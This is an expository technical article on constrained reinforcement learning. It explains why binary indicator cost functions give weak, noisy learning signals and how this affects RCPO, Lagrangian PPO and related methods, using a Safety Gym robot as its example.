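# Indicator cost functions in constrained reinforcement learning: why they teach poorly, and how RCPO, Lagrangian PPO and P3O are affected

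## Constrained reinforcement learning and the indicator cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. The cost usually represents some kind of harm, such as a collision or an overload in a power grid. Researchers use the framework mostly for safety, because it lets them specify what the agent should achieve separately from what it must avoid.

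The running example is a small wheeled robot that must reach a goal on a floor with obstacles. It has two motors, one for each driving wheel. An episode, meaning one run from start to reset, lasts 1,000 time steps. The cost is 1 on each step in which the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The example follows the Car robot in a suite of simulated tasks that OpenAI announced in *Safety Gym* (2019). The reward follows the formula in *Goal*, a task page in the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, the suite's successor. On each step, the robot's current distance to the goal is subtracted from its previous distance and the result is multiplied by a constant, with a bonus added on arrival.

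### The problem and its budget

At each step t the robot is in a state s_t (its position, its speed and where the nearby objects are) and takes an action a_t, a pair of motor commands. The policy π is the rule by which it chooses: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The environment answers with a reward and a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

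J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and E averages over the chance in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later; at γ = 1 the return is a plain total. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from state to state make up a Markov decision process.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d. The problem becomes

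maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ].

J_C is the cost return. It has the same form as J_R, with cost in place of reward, so the methods of ordinary reinforcement learning also apply to it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways to write a safety constraint, some of which require safety at every step. A limit on the expected total cost is among the most popular, and three widely used training methods, RCPO, Lagrangian PPO and P3O, all start from it.

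An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) points out that a CMDP may not, because of its budget. Suppose the robot has a fast route with 4 expected steps of contact and a slow route with none, and the budget is 1. The best policy takes the fast route one time in four.

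A budget lets the designer set the acceptable collision rate directly, which subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision does not. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per crash. If the fare is high enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. With a constraint, training adjusts the fine until the car meets the crash rate the designer chose. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, states the difficulty with fixed penalties more formally: before training, no one can invert the map from a penalty to the safety level it will produce.

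Roy and colleagues tested how often guessed penalties work. They trained agents to navigate to a goal under up to three extra requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and keeping enough energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had a fixed penalty, for which they tried seven values. With the marker requirement alone, many values worked. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 trained agents satisfied both and still navigated well. With three, none of the 343 did. A finer grid of values might have produced a few successes, but each combination requires a full training run.

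### How a policy improves

The policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. The policy gradient is the direction of change that raises the expected return fastest. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of it from sampled behaviour: the average, over the sampled steps, of

A_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t).

The first factor, A_t, is a score for how well the action a_t turned out. The second is the direction that makes that action more likely in the state s_t. Actions with positive scores become more likely, and those with negative scores become less likely. The formula never differentiates the reward. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for any bounded function of the whole episode, which includes costs that jump from 0 to 1. Training on an indicator cost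 is therefore valid, even though the cost's slope is zero almost everywhere.

The crudest score is the return of the whole episode, which credits each action with all the reward in the episode, including reward received before the action. A better score uses a critic, a second network V(s) that predicts the future return from a state under the current policy. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's predictions and targets computed from the data, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes. A cost critic, V_C(s), predicts future cost in the same way. In the running example, it predicts how many more steps of contact will occur. Critics make the gradient estimate less noisy, but their errors bias it.

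A score becomes informative when it is compared with the critic's prediction. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu et al., 2024) defines the advantage as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The cost advantage is the same difference for cost. If the robot is heading for a pillar and the expected number of further steps in contact is 0.3, falling to 0.1 once it steers left, then steering left has a cost advantage of −0.2. Because lower cost is better, a negative cost advantage marks a good action, as a positive advantage does for reward.

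A policy gradient is reliable only near the policy that produced the data, and a large step can wreck a good policy. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a popular remedy, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. One iteration runs the current policy to collect a batch, estimates the advantages, and then makes several passes over the batch, updating the policy and the critic. Let ρ_t be the probability of the sampled action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the notation of *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), slightly simplified, PPO maximises the average of

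min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ),

where clip cuts the ratio off at the two limits. Take ε = 0.2 and a good action that had probability 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective; going further brings nothing more from that sample, so the incentive stops there. The minimum matters in the opposite case. If the probability of that good action has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and the gradient still pulls the probability back up.

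### The Lagrangian

PPO maximises a single quantity and a CMDP has two. Lagrangian relaxation, which Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most common approach to constraints on totals, merges them into

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward one unit of cost takes away. The task is to find the policy that maximises L when λ is chosen to minimise L for that policy. For a policy over budget, J_C − d is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without limit, so the policy cannot be the solution. For a policy within budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. This problem therefore has the same solution as the original, without an explicit cost constraint.

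Training cannot search over every λ for every policy, so it alternates. First it improves the policy while λ stays fixed, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc. Then it measures the cost return of the policy and moves the multiplier, by the rule in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

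Here η is a step size. With a budget of 25, a measured cost return of 60 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.35, and so does the penalty subtracted from the robot's reward for each step of contact. Once the cost return falls below 25, λ decreases, but never below zero.

Part of the penalty choice remains, because someone still has to set η and the starting value of λ. According to OmniSafe, high values can leave the agent with little reward, while low values can leave it violating the constraint. Liu and colleagues add that policies do not satisfy the constraint consistently during training. The limited guarantee applies only to the end point of training.

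### What an indicator cost adds up to

So far c could be almost any number: the force of an impact, or the robot's speed near a pillar. An indicator cost is the plainest option, c(s, a) ∈ {0, 1}, with 1 on an unsafe step and 0 on every other. The average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1. Without discounting, therefore,

J_C(π) = Σ P(step t is unsafe),

which is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode.

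If the episode ends at the first unsafe step, the total cost is either 0 or 1, so J_C is the probability that the episode ends in failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove this for processes with "error states", such as a chemical plant whose pressure has passed a danger mark. Their proof adds a dummy state that every finished episode enters, and assigns a cost of 1 to the transition from an error state to the dummy state, so that the cost is counted exactly once. A budget of 0.01 then limits the probability of failure to 1% per episode.

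When episodes continue after a collision, the expected number of unsafe steps can differ from the probability of a collision. For example, one robot might brush an obstacle for 5 steps in every episode, while another drives cleanly in 99 episodes out of 100 and spends 500 steps wedged against a pillar in the remaining one. Both have a cost return of 5, but the first collides in every episode and the second in only 1% of them. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 on the expected count therefore guarantees a collision probability of at most 1%, though it may rule out policies that would have met the 1% limit. Mestres and colleagues make the same point about their own version of the cost, where satisfying the limit on the total implies satisfying the probability limit, but not the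 reverse. The inequality is useless for a budget of 1 or more, since no probability exceeds 1.

Discounting also distorts the count. At γ = 0.99, a collision on step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the sum, while a collision on the first step adds 1. To handle this, Roy and colleagues compare the budget with the undiscounted average of the cost over a batch, but train the cost critic with a discount factor below 1 for numerical stability. The multiplier and the critic therefore respond to somewhat different quantities.

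### Why designers choose it

An indicator cost is easy to specify because "Do not touch the obstacles" becomes a contact test, and the designer need not decide whether a near miss at high speed is worse than a gentle scrape. Geibel and Wysotzki had another reason to avoid putting a numerical value on harm. In their chemical plant, the return is the yield, and they thought it inappropriate to measure a potentially fatal explosion in the same units. A large negative reward would make the agent avoid explosions in general, but it would not give the operator a figure for the risk.

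An indicator cost also makes the budget easier to interpret, and Roy and colleagues give the fullest argument for this. With an arbitrary cost function, it is hard to know beforehand whether a budget of 10 is strict or lax. They cite earlier work on simulated robots where choosing thresholds required first training an unconstrained agent to find the range of the costs. Dividing an indicator's total by the number of steps (or, under discounting, by the sum of the discount weights) gives the rate of unsafe steps, which lies between 0 and 1. A designer can therefore specify "at most 1% of the time" without a trial run. Reversing a requirement is just as simple, because 1 − c is also an indicator. This interpretation of the budget depends on training finding a policy that meets the constraint, and it doesn't show how well the agent learns from a signal that is zero on almost every step.

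Safety Gym made this choice the default for much later work. Its 18 constrained benchmark environments combine three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities, and the layout changes every episode. The unsafe elements range from rigid pillars to "hazards", which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not enter. According to Ray and colleagues, the cost functions are by default simple indicators, with c_t = 1 if the agent has done the unsafe thing and 0 otherwise. At each step the environment returns a cost for each kind of unsafe element and an aggregate cost, which can be either their sum or an indicator of whether any was nonzero. Safety Gym does not set a cost budget, which the paper leaves to the human designer.

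In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used the single aggregate indicator and summed it without discounting. A step on which the robot hits a vase inside a hazard therefore counts once. They set d = 25 for every robot and task, which over 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.025, or one unsafe step in forty. This limit does not bound the chance of a collision, because a robot could make contact in every episode and stay within budget.

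Safety Gym supports both sparse rewards, given only when the robot reaches the goal, and dense rewards, which include a shaping term for progress along the way. All the benchmark environments use dense rewards, but their costs have no shaping term. The robot's reward therefore changes as it moves toward the goal, while its cost stays at 0 until the step on which it makes contact with an obstacle.

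## Why a binary cost gives a weak and noisy learning signal

Since a policy gradient never differentiates the cost, the indicator's jump from 0 to 1 is no obstacle in itself for RCPO, Lagrangian PPO or P3O. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of gradient estimators, shows why in a few lines. Write the expected cost as an average over outcomes x,

E[c] = ∫ c(x) p(x; θ) dx,

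where p(x; θ) is the probability density of outcome x under a policy with parameters θ. A change in θ alters p and leaves c alone, so

∇E[c] = ∫ c(x) ∇p(x; θ) dx = E[ c(x) ∇ log p(x; θ) ].

The derivation requires p to vary smoothly with θ, which it does when a neural network sets the mean of a motor command and the policy adds Gaussian noise. It does not require c to be smooth. In one of the ordinary applications in the survey, c is an indicator whose expected value is the probability that a new experimental design beats the best one so far.

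Suppose the robot approaches a pillar and the policy samples a steering command from a distribution. Each command makes the robot either hit or miss the pillar. But the probability of a hit changes gradually as the mean of the distribution shifts, and the gradient measures this change.

With an indicator cost, policy gradients can still follow the slope of the expected cost, but that slope is often tiny, and the learner has to estimate it from samples whose cost is nearly always zero. The indicator's jump is a problem for a different family of estimators, which move the parameters inside the cost function and differentiate the cost directly. On an indicator, these would return zero almost everywhere, and the survey rules them out for costs that have no derivative.

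### One action and one threshold

The simplest example of the problem has one action and no later steps. The policy draws a speed a from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. Any speed above a threshold w is unsafe and has a cost of 1. Let z = w − θ, the distance from the average speed to the threshold. The probability of a violation is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The derivative of this probability with respect to θ is φ(z), the height of the policy's bell curve at the threshold.

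That height is 0.242 at z = 1 and 0.0044 at z = 3. It is also 0.0044 at z = −3, where the average speed is far beyond the threshold and almost every action is unsafe. A small shift in θ changes the outcome only for actions already close to w, and few actions are that close at z = 3 or z = −3. The gradient is therefore small both when violations are rare and when nearly every action is unsafe.

The survey gives a more general explanation. The gradient equals the covariance between the cost and ∇ log p, and the square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances. An indicator that equals 1 with probability P has variance P(1 − P), which approaches zero as P approaches 0 or 1. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for language models trained on a reward. If the sampled answers to a prompt all earn nearly the same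 reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, including under PPO. Optimizers that rescale the gradient do not fix this, because they rescale it for the whole batch and the other prompts still dominate. Raising the multiplier λ has a similar limitation, because it enlarges a small cost gradient and its noise by the same factor.

A cost that rises linearly from two units before the threshold, max(0, a − (w − 2)), has a gradient equal to the probability that an action lands on its sloping part. This probability is Φ(2 − z), or 0.159 at z = 3, which is 36 times the indicator's gradient of 0.0044. The two costs have different scales, so this ratio is not a fair comparison. Multiplying the indicator by 36 would make the gradients equal at z = 3 without giving the policy any more information.

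A fairer measure is the number of samples needed for the standard error of the gradient estimate to fall to the size of the true gradient, since rescaling either cost leaves this number unchanged. Each sampled action contributes c(a)(a − θ) to the estimate, because ∇ log p is a − θ for this distribution. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so the number needed is the variance of one contribution divided by the squared gradient. For the indicator at z = 3, the mean square of a contribution is zφ(z) + 1 − Φ(z) = 0.01465. Subtracting the squared gradient gives the variance, and dividing the variance by the squared gradient gives about 745 samples. For the ramp, the mean square is 0.393 and the same steps give about 15 samples.

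| z | Chance of violation | Indicator: gradient | Indicator: samples | Ramp: gradient | Ramp: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.242 | 6 | 0.841 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.054 | 44 | 0.500 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.0044 | 745 | 0.159 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.00013 | about 32,000 | 0.023 | 98 |
| −3 | 99.87% | 0.0044 | about 50,000 | 1.000 | 27 |

At z = 1, the two costs give about equally good learning signals. At z = 3, a set of 745 actions contains on average one unsafe action, and the indicator's entire signal comes from that action. With the ramp, 16% of actions carry information. The ramp's signal also fades once the policy has moved well clear of the ramp, but later than the indicator's.

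Subtracting a constant from the cost, called a baseline, is a standard way to remove most of the large count in the last row. As the survey explains, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇ log p averages to zero. With the average cost as the baseline, the count at z = −3 drops from about 50,000 to 743. At z = 3, it drops only from 745 to 743, because the average cost there is already almost zero. A baseline therefore barely reduces variance when violations are rare, which is what a strict budget is meant to achieve.

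Suppose that in this example the reward grows at a steady rate with speed. Training settles where the multiplier λ times φ(z) equals that rate. Because φ(3) is 33 times φ(4), holding the average speed four units below the threshold takes a multiplier 33 times as large as holding it three units below. On the other side of the threshold, the balance is unstable. A policy that starts deep in the unsafe region gets only a slight push back, and if the reward outweighs that push, the policy moves further in, where the push is even weaker. The ramp still has a gradient of nearly 1 there because it keeps rising past w.

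These counts don't predict how many samples a robot would need, because a real policy has thousands of parameters, acts over a thousand steps and usually has a critic. The ramp cost is also above zero at some speeds that break no rule, so limiting its total is a different constraint from limiting the total binary cost.

### Batches without a failure

Suppose the robot collides in 1% of its episodes and each update uses a batch of 30. The chance that a batch contains no collisions is 0.99 to the power 30, or about 74%. Without a critic, each episode contributes to the cost gradient its total cost multiplied by the direction that would make its actions more likely, so a batch with no collisions gives an estimate of exactly zero. The policy is then updated on the reward alone, and nothing in that update discourages a shorter path past the pillar.

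Because the estimate is right on average, the cost gradients from the other 26% of batches average nearly four times the true gradient. Each comes from one or two episodes in which most of the actions had nothing to do with the crash.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, put a floor under this noise. They look at relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the squared size of the thing estimated. If only a fraction q of episodes contribute anything other than zero, the relative variance of a gradient from N independent episodes is at least

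(1 − q) / (qN).

The floor holds for every policy, but a matching upper limit needs further assumptions. With q = 0.01 and N = 30, the floor is 3.3, so the noise is larger than the signal. Lowering the floor to 1 takes 99 episodes, or 999 if the failure rate is one in a thousand. In the Gaussian example at z = 3, the floor is 740 samples and the actual figure is 745, so nearly all of the noise there comes from the rarity of failures.

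Their analysis uses an indicator for the whole episode, which equals 1 when the episode's total cost exceeds a limit. For the step-by-step indicator of Safety Gym, q is the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step. They also tested whether the pattern holds when a critic supplies the advantages. On a four-by-four frozen lake grid, where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, the relative variance of the indicator's gradient still grew as they tightened the permitted violation probability, across 30 random seeds. The relative variance did not grow with their proposed method, which uses the mean and variance of the total cost. This benefit depends on many episodes having some cost, and by their own analysis it vanishes when such episodes are as rare as violations, so a better formula cannot supply information that is missing from the cost.

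The measured cost return, which is used to update the multiplier λ, has the same problem. Suppose the budget is 0.01 collisions per episode and the policy collides at exactly that rate. In 74% of 30-episode batches, the measured cost is 0 and λ falls by 0.01η, where η is the step size. In the rest, the measured cost is at least 1/30 and λ rises by at least 0.023η. Sampling noise therefore changes λ even though the policy meets its budget.

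The safety signal can also vanish when failures are common, if safety rather than failure is coded as 1. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) derives the gradient of the probability of staying safe for a whole episode. In its simplest form, the estimate multiplies the safety indicators of all the steps together, so an episode contributes only if every step was safe. Early in training, when nearly every episode contains a violation, the safety part of the update is usually zero. Coding failure as 1 gives the same expected gradient with the opposite sign, because the two indicators for an episode always add up to 1. When the robot is almost always safe, the paper's coding produces a nonzero estimate from every batch, but the estimate from a batch without failures is pure noise, as in the last row of the table.

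### Near misses

The cost for a step is 0 whether the robot passes a pillar with a centimetre to spare or crosses an empty floor. An episode full of near misses therefore has the same total cost as an episode of careful driving, so the cost gives the learning algorithm no basis for favouring either.

A near miss often earns more reward than a wider pass because the path closer to the pillar is shorter. A near miss that saves time therefore has a positive reward advantage and no cost to offset it, so training makes it more likely. Training corrects this only after some later attempts end in contact. A robot that can reliably clear the pillar by a centimetre is doing nothing unsafe and deserves no penalty, but until a collision occurs, the indicator cost is the same for this robot as for one that missed the pillar by luck.

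Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, describe the same gap in terms of neighbouring states. When a forward command ends in a collision, the same command would also cause one from many nearby positions, and anyone who knows the robot's size and speed can work out roughly which ones. The indicator marks only the state the robot reached, so the agent has to discover the others through further collisions. Marchesini and colleagues instead use a violation metric that penalises unsafe choices across that whole neighbourhood. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the diagnosis, but four of the five also wrote the earlier paper, so this is hardly independent support.

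*AutoCost* (2023) compares indicator costs to sparse rewards, a much older difficulty in reinforcement learning. The comparison is only partly right, because an agent that finds a rare reward seeks it again and so collects more data about it, while an agent that learns to avoid a rare cost collects less data about that cost as it improves.

### What a cost critic can repair

In principle, a cost critic solves the problem of near misses. If it has learned that a robot at a given distance and speed usually hits the pillar, V_C is high well before the robot gets there, and an action that steers away gets a negative cost advantage even in an episode with no collision. A batch without failures can therefore still produce a useful cost gradient. Chen and colleagues show this effect in their own setting by replacing the product over all steps with a record of safety so far, multiplied by the predicted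 probability of staying safe afterwards. An episode that becomes unsafe at step 600 now contributes through its first 600 steps. They prove that this reduces the variance of the factor multiplying the policy's directions, though they acknowledge that the proof does not cover the directions.

So a good critic would help a great deal. But the critic has to learn from the same indicator.

The critic's targets are discounted, as in the definition in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so a single step of contact 50 steps ahead is worth 0.61 at γ = 0.99 and 0.08 at γ = 0.95. The smaller discount factor makes the targets less noisy, because fewer unrelated later events affect them, but it also gives the robot less warning. If only one run in twenty from a given state ends in that contact, the expected values fall to 0.03 and 0.004, and the cost advantage is a difference between values this small.

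Most of the critic's targets are exactly zero. Suppose a batch has 30 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the only contact is a single step late in one episode. With γ = 0.99, about 460 of the 30,000 steps have a target above 0.01. With γ = 0.95, about 90 do. At the higher discount factor, a critic that predicted zero everywhere would have a mean squared error of only 0.0017, so a low training loss is not evidence that the critic has learned which states are dangerous. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) makes a related observation about costs recorded once per episode, and spreads them back over the steps to make the critic's regression problem easier.

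The cost critic gets more nonzero targets only if the agent has more collisions. Marchesini and colleagues' central complaint is that the agent must visit many unsafe states before its cost critic becomes useful, even though the goal is to visit few. They add that learned value functions already give poor estimates, a known weakness of deep reinforcement learning that sparse costs make worse.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which agents train on the predictions of a learned model. There are two actions and the budget is 0. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0; the unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1. The model has learned the rewards correctly, but its data contained no unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one. Each round, the real cost violates the constraint and the multiplier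 rises, but the agent's choice doesn't change because the penalty is λ times the predicted cost, which is zero for both actions. The example keeps the model fixed. A learner that retrained its model on the real costs would eventually correct itself, though it would keep violating the constraint until then. The example shows how a constrained learner can continue to violate the constraint even with a large and growing multiplier.

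A binary cost can also destabilize methods that rely on disagreement between several critics. *COP-Q* (2026) trains simulated walking robots with a group of critics and uses the spread of their estimates. With a binary safety signal for staying upright, the critics' estimates became nearly identical, and the calculation based on their spread became numerically unstable. Training was especially erratic for the hopping robot and the humanoid. The simpler two-critic baseline did as well on safety, so the weakness is more in that particular calculation than in critics generally.

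Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the indicator a "pulse" and point out that it penalises an action only after the danger has occurred. Once the policy stops having collisions, its new data contain no cost, so the critic's targets near the pillar drop toward zero and its estimate of the danger fades. The reward then draws the robot back toward the pillar until it collides again. Methods like PPO are vulnerable to this cycle because they discard each batch after use.

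Ma and colleagues conclude that such an agent cannot learn a policy with no violations, citing Safety Gym training runs in which standard methods with a budget of 0 never reached zero violations. This is too strong as a general claim. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) also set the budget to 0 and ran constrained policy optimization, an older method designed to keep every update within the constraint. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, it finished with an average cost of 0.0 and a high reward. The robot controls its speed almost directly, so the critic has little to predict. But on the navigation tasks with many hazards, no method they tried came close to perfect safety.

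Wagner and colleagues also ran their own algorithm with and without learned critics. Without them, it estimated advantages from complete episodes. This version was safer but earned less reward. After an adjustment to the setting that trades safety against reward, the two versions performed about equally, and the one without critics needed less than a tenth of the computation. This is evidence against the idea that the critic makes up for a sparse cost. The cost critic may have learned too little to help, or violations may have been common enough that the algorithm could learn without it, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

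#### Giving the agent the state of the constraint

If the difficulty is learning from rare events which features of a scene signal danger, then giving the agent such a feature directly should help, even if the cost stays the same. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment of this kind in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They write a constraint as a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states during the episode and enters a special state when a violation occurs. They then give the automaton's current state to the agent's networks as an extra input.

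In Safety Gym, the automaton tracks proximity by sorting the strongest reading from the robot's hazard sensors, which grows as a hazard gets closer, into one of ten levels. The violation is still contact, as in the original benchmark. Quint and colleagues trained Lagrangian PPO with and without the extra input on 12 tasks, using a budget of 25 and the settings of Ray and colleagues.

The cost rate, measured over all of training, was lower with the extra input in 11 of the 12 tasks, sometimes by a large margin. As a fraction of an unconstrained agent's cost rate, it fell from 0.54 to 0.06 when the simple Point robot had to push a box, and from 0.42 to 0.07 when the Car robot did the same task. In the task closest to the running example, where the Car robot drives to a goal among the smaller number of obstacles, it fell from 0.45 to 0.28. In six tasks the agent had both a lower cost rate and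 a higher return. Results were generally worse at the start of training, while the networks learned to use the new input.

Violations at the end of training were lower in nine tasks and higher in three, and the return fell in five. The figures are averages without error bars, so the smaller differences mean little. The result is still informative because the automaton's state was computed from sensor readings the robot already had. The agent gained only a convenient summary of those readings, not new information or a denser cost. A good part of the baseline's extra collisions seems to have happened because it had to learn that summary from scratch.

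Quint and colleagues also describe how a sparse cost can damage task performance. The penalty for each violation has to be large compared with the reward to keep violations infrequent. If the agent receives a few of these penalties early, it may settle on an unnecessarily cautious policy and stop exploring before it has learned which of its actions caused them.

### When the weak signal does little harm

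The signal is this weak and noisy only when violations are rare, and in many benchmark runs they aren't. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy that exactly uses up a budget of 25 has a violation rate of 2.5%, or about 750 unsafe steps in a batch of 30 episodes. If each step were an action from the Gaussian example, that rate would correspond to z = 1.96, where the indicator needs about 40 samples for its gradient to match the noise. At a rate of 0.1%, it would need about 1,000 samples, or one full episode. Real steps are not independent, since a robot that enters a hazard tends to stay there for a while, but the contrast between loose and strict budgets still holds.

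Very frequent violations are also less of a problem for the robot than for the single action at z = −3, because Safety Gym counts unsafe steps. A robot that touches something in every episode can still have 60 steps of contact in one and 20 in another, and the learner can use that difference to tell which behaviour was better. An indicator for the whole episode would equal 1 in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

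A loose budget also helps because λ falls toward zero while the cost return stays under the budget, so a noisy cost gradient does little damage. The signal is best early in training, when the robot collides often, and gets worse as the policy improves. With d = 25, training may stop well before this matters, but with a budget of 0 or 0.01, the hardest part of the learning happens when the signal is worst.

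Even with a strict budget, sparse costs don't necessarily explain poor learning. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations on the harder navigation tasks partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, because every method they tested fell short. But their figures rule out the simplest version of that explanation, which is that many batches contained no violations. With the Car robot on the harder goal task, their algorithm completed 66% of episodes without a violation and had an average cost of 18 per episode. Each update used 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, so roughly seven episodes would have contained violations, with an average of more than 50 unsafe steps each. Batches without violations must therefore have been very rare. If the indicator was limiting learning on that task, the likelier reason is that the 13 or so episodes without violations all had zero cost, however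 close the robot came to the hazards.

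## RCPO: subtracting the weighted cost from the reward

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) is the most direct way to turn the Lagrangian into a training algorithm. At every step it subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method maximises the result. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) present it as a few extra lines in a standard actor-critic program, which trains a policy (the actor) together with a critic.

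### The algorithm

Suppose the robot moves closer to the goal and earns a reward of 0.02 while λ is 0.5. If it touches nothing, the penalised reward is also 0.02. If it touches a pillar, the penalised reward is 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.48. In general,

r̂ = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a).

A single critic, V̂, predicts the discounted sum of r̂ from each state. Its target for the state s_t is r̂_t + γ V̂(s_{t+1}), the penalised reward just received plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. This is temporal-difference learning, which lets the critic learn before the episode ends. The policy gradient uses the target minus V̂(s_t) as the action's score, and RCPO updates λ as usual.

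The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest of all. The policy and λ are therefore effectively fixed while the critic learns, and λ is effectively fixed while the policy learns. Tessler and colleagues also let the penalty adapt for a practical reason. If it is large from the start, the agent may focus only on the constraint and settle on a poor policy before it has learned to earn any reward. In their robot experiments, λ starts at 0. With an indicator cost, this also gives the critic some collisions to learn from, because the robot collides often while the penalty is small.

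### The guiding penalty

Tessler and colleagues wanted a method for constraints that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on the average torque in an episode or on the probability of a crash. These constraints are hard for a critic to learn because temporal-difference learning relies on splitting a discounted sum into the current step's cost plus γ times the sum from the next state. An average over the episode does not split this way, because each step's weight depends on the episode's length. Without a critic, the policy would have to learn from the totals of complete episodes, which are much noisier.

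RCPO therefore trains the policy and the critic on a substitute, the discounted sum of the per-step costs, which Tessler and colleagues call a guiding penalty. This penalty determines which way the policy moves to reduce cost. RCPO still updates λ, which sets how heavily that cost counts, using the original constraint measured on complete episodes.

For the robot with a budget on its number of contact steps, the guiding penalty is that number with later contacts discounted. If a crash ends the episode and the constraint limits the crash probability, the guiding penalty is that probability with later crashes discounted. The convergence proof depends on this difference between the guiding penalty and the constrained quantity.

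### What the convergence theorem requires

Under the theorem's conditions, RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that meets the constraint. Some of these conditions are technical: expected returns are bounded, the step sizes shrink at suitable rates, and λ has no upper limit. The hardest condition to meet is that every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the original constraint. A policy is a local minimum if no small change to it reduces the guiding penalty.

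This condition is needed because λ keeps rising as long as the policy is over budget. Eventually the reward hardly matters, and the updates mostly just reduce the guiding penalty. If the policy can get stuck at a point that violates the constraint, a larger λ will not free it. Tessler and colleagues illustrate the condition with a limit on average torque. Zero torque at every step is within the limit and minimises both the average and the discounted sum. The condition therefore holds if the policy can reach zero torque by gradient descent.

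An indicator cost can meet the condition in the same way, through a robot that stays clear of every obstacle, but discounting can make the condition fail. Suppose the policy can only choose between two routes to the goal. The first has a 2% chance of a crash at step 5, the second has a 10% chance at step 200, and the limit on crash probability is 5%. At γ = 0.99, the guiding penalty is 0.019 for the first route and 0.013 for the second, so it favours the route with five times the crash probability. λ then rises forever, pushing the policy ever harder toward the route that violates the limit. Where the condition fails, Tessler and colleagues suggest estimating the gradient of the original constraint from complete episodes, which gives up the critic's lower variance.

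Even when the condition holds, the guarantee may be of little use in a finite run. In the example with one action and a speed threshold, the probability of a violation falls steadily as the average speed falls, so there is no bad local minimum. But if the average speed starts three units above the threshold, the slope of that probability is only 0.0044. If the reward grows by 1 for each unit of speed, the cost outweighs the reward only once λ exceeds 1/0.0044, or about 226. The measured cost is at most 1, so λ rises by at most its step size per update. At the step size of 0.000025 that Tessler and colleagues used in their grid experiment, λ would need at least 9 million updates, and more if the average speed drifts further above the threshold.

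This calculation uses the exact gradient. Estimates from samples add noise because the events are rare, and the theorem removes that noise only in the limit, as the number of samples grows without bound and the step sizes shrink. The theorem also assumes that the critic has converged for each new policy. If a policy rarely crashes, this requires waiting for enough crashes for the critic to learn from. The theorem guarantees only that the constraint is satisfied, which a robot could achieve by never leaving its starting point.

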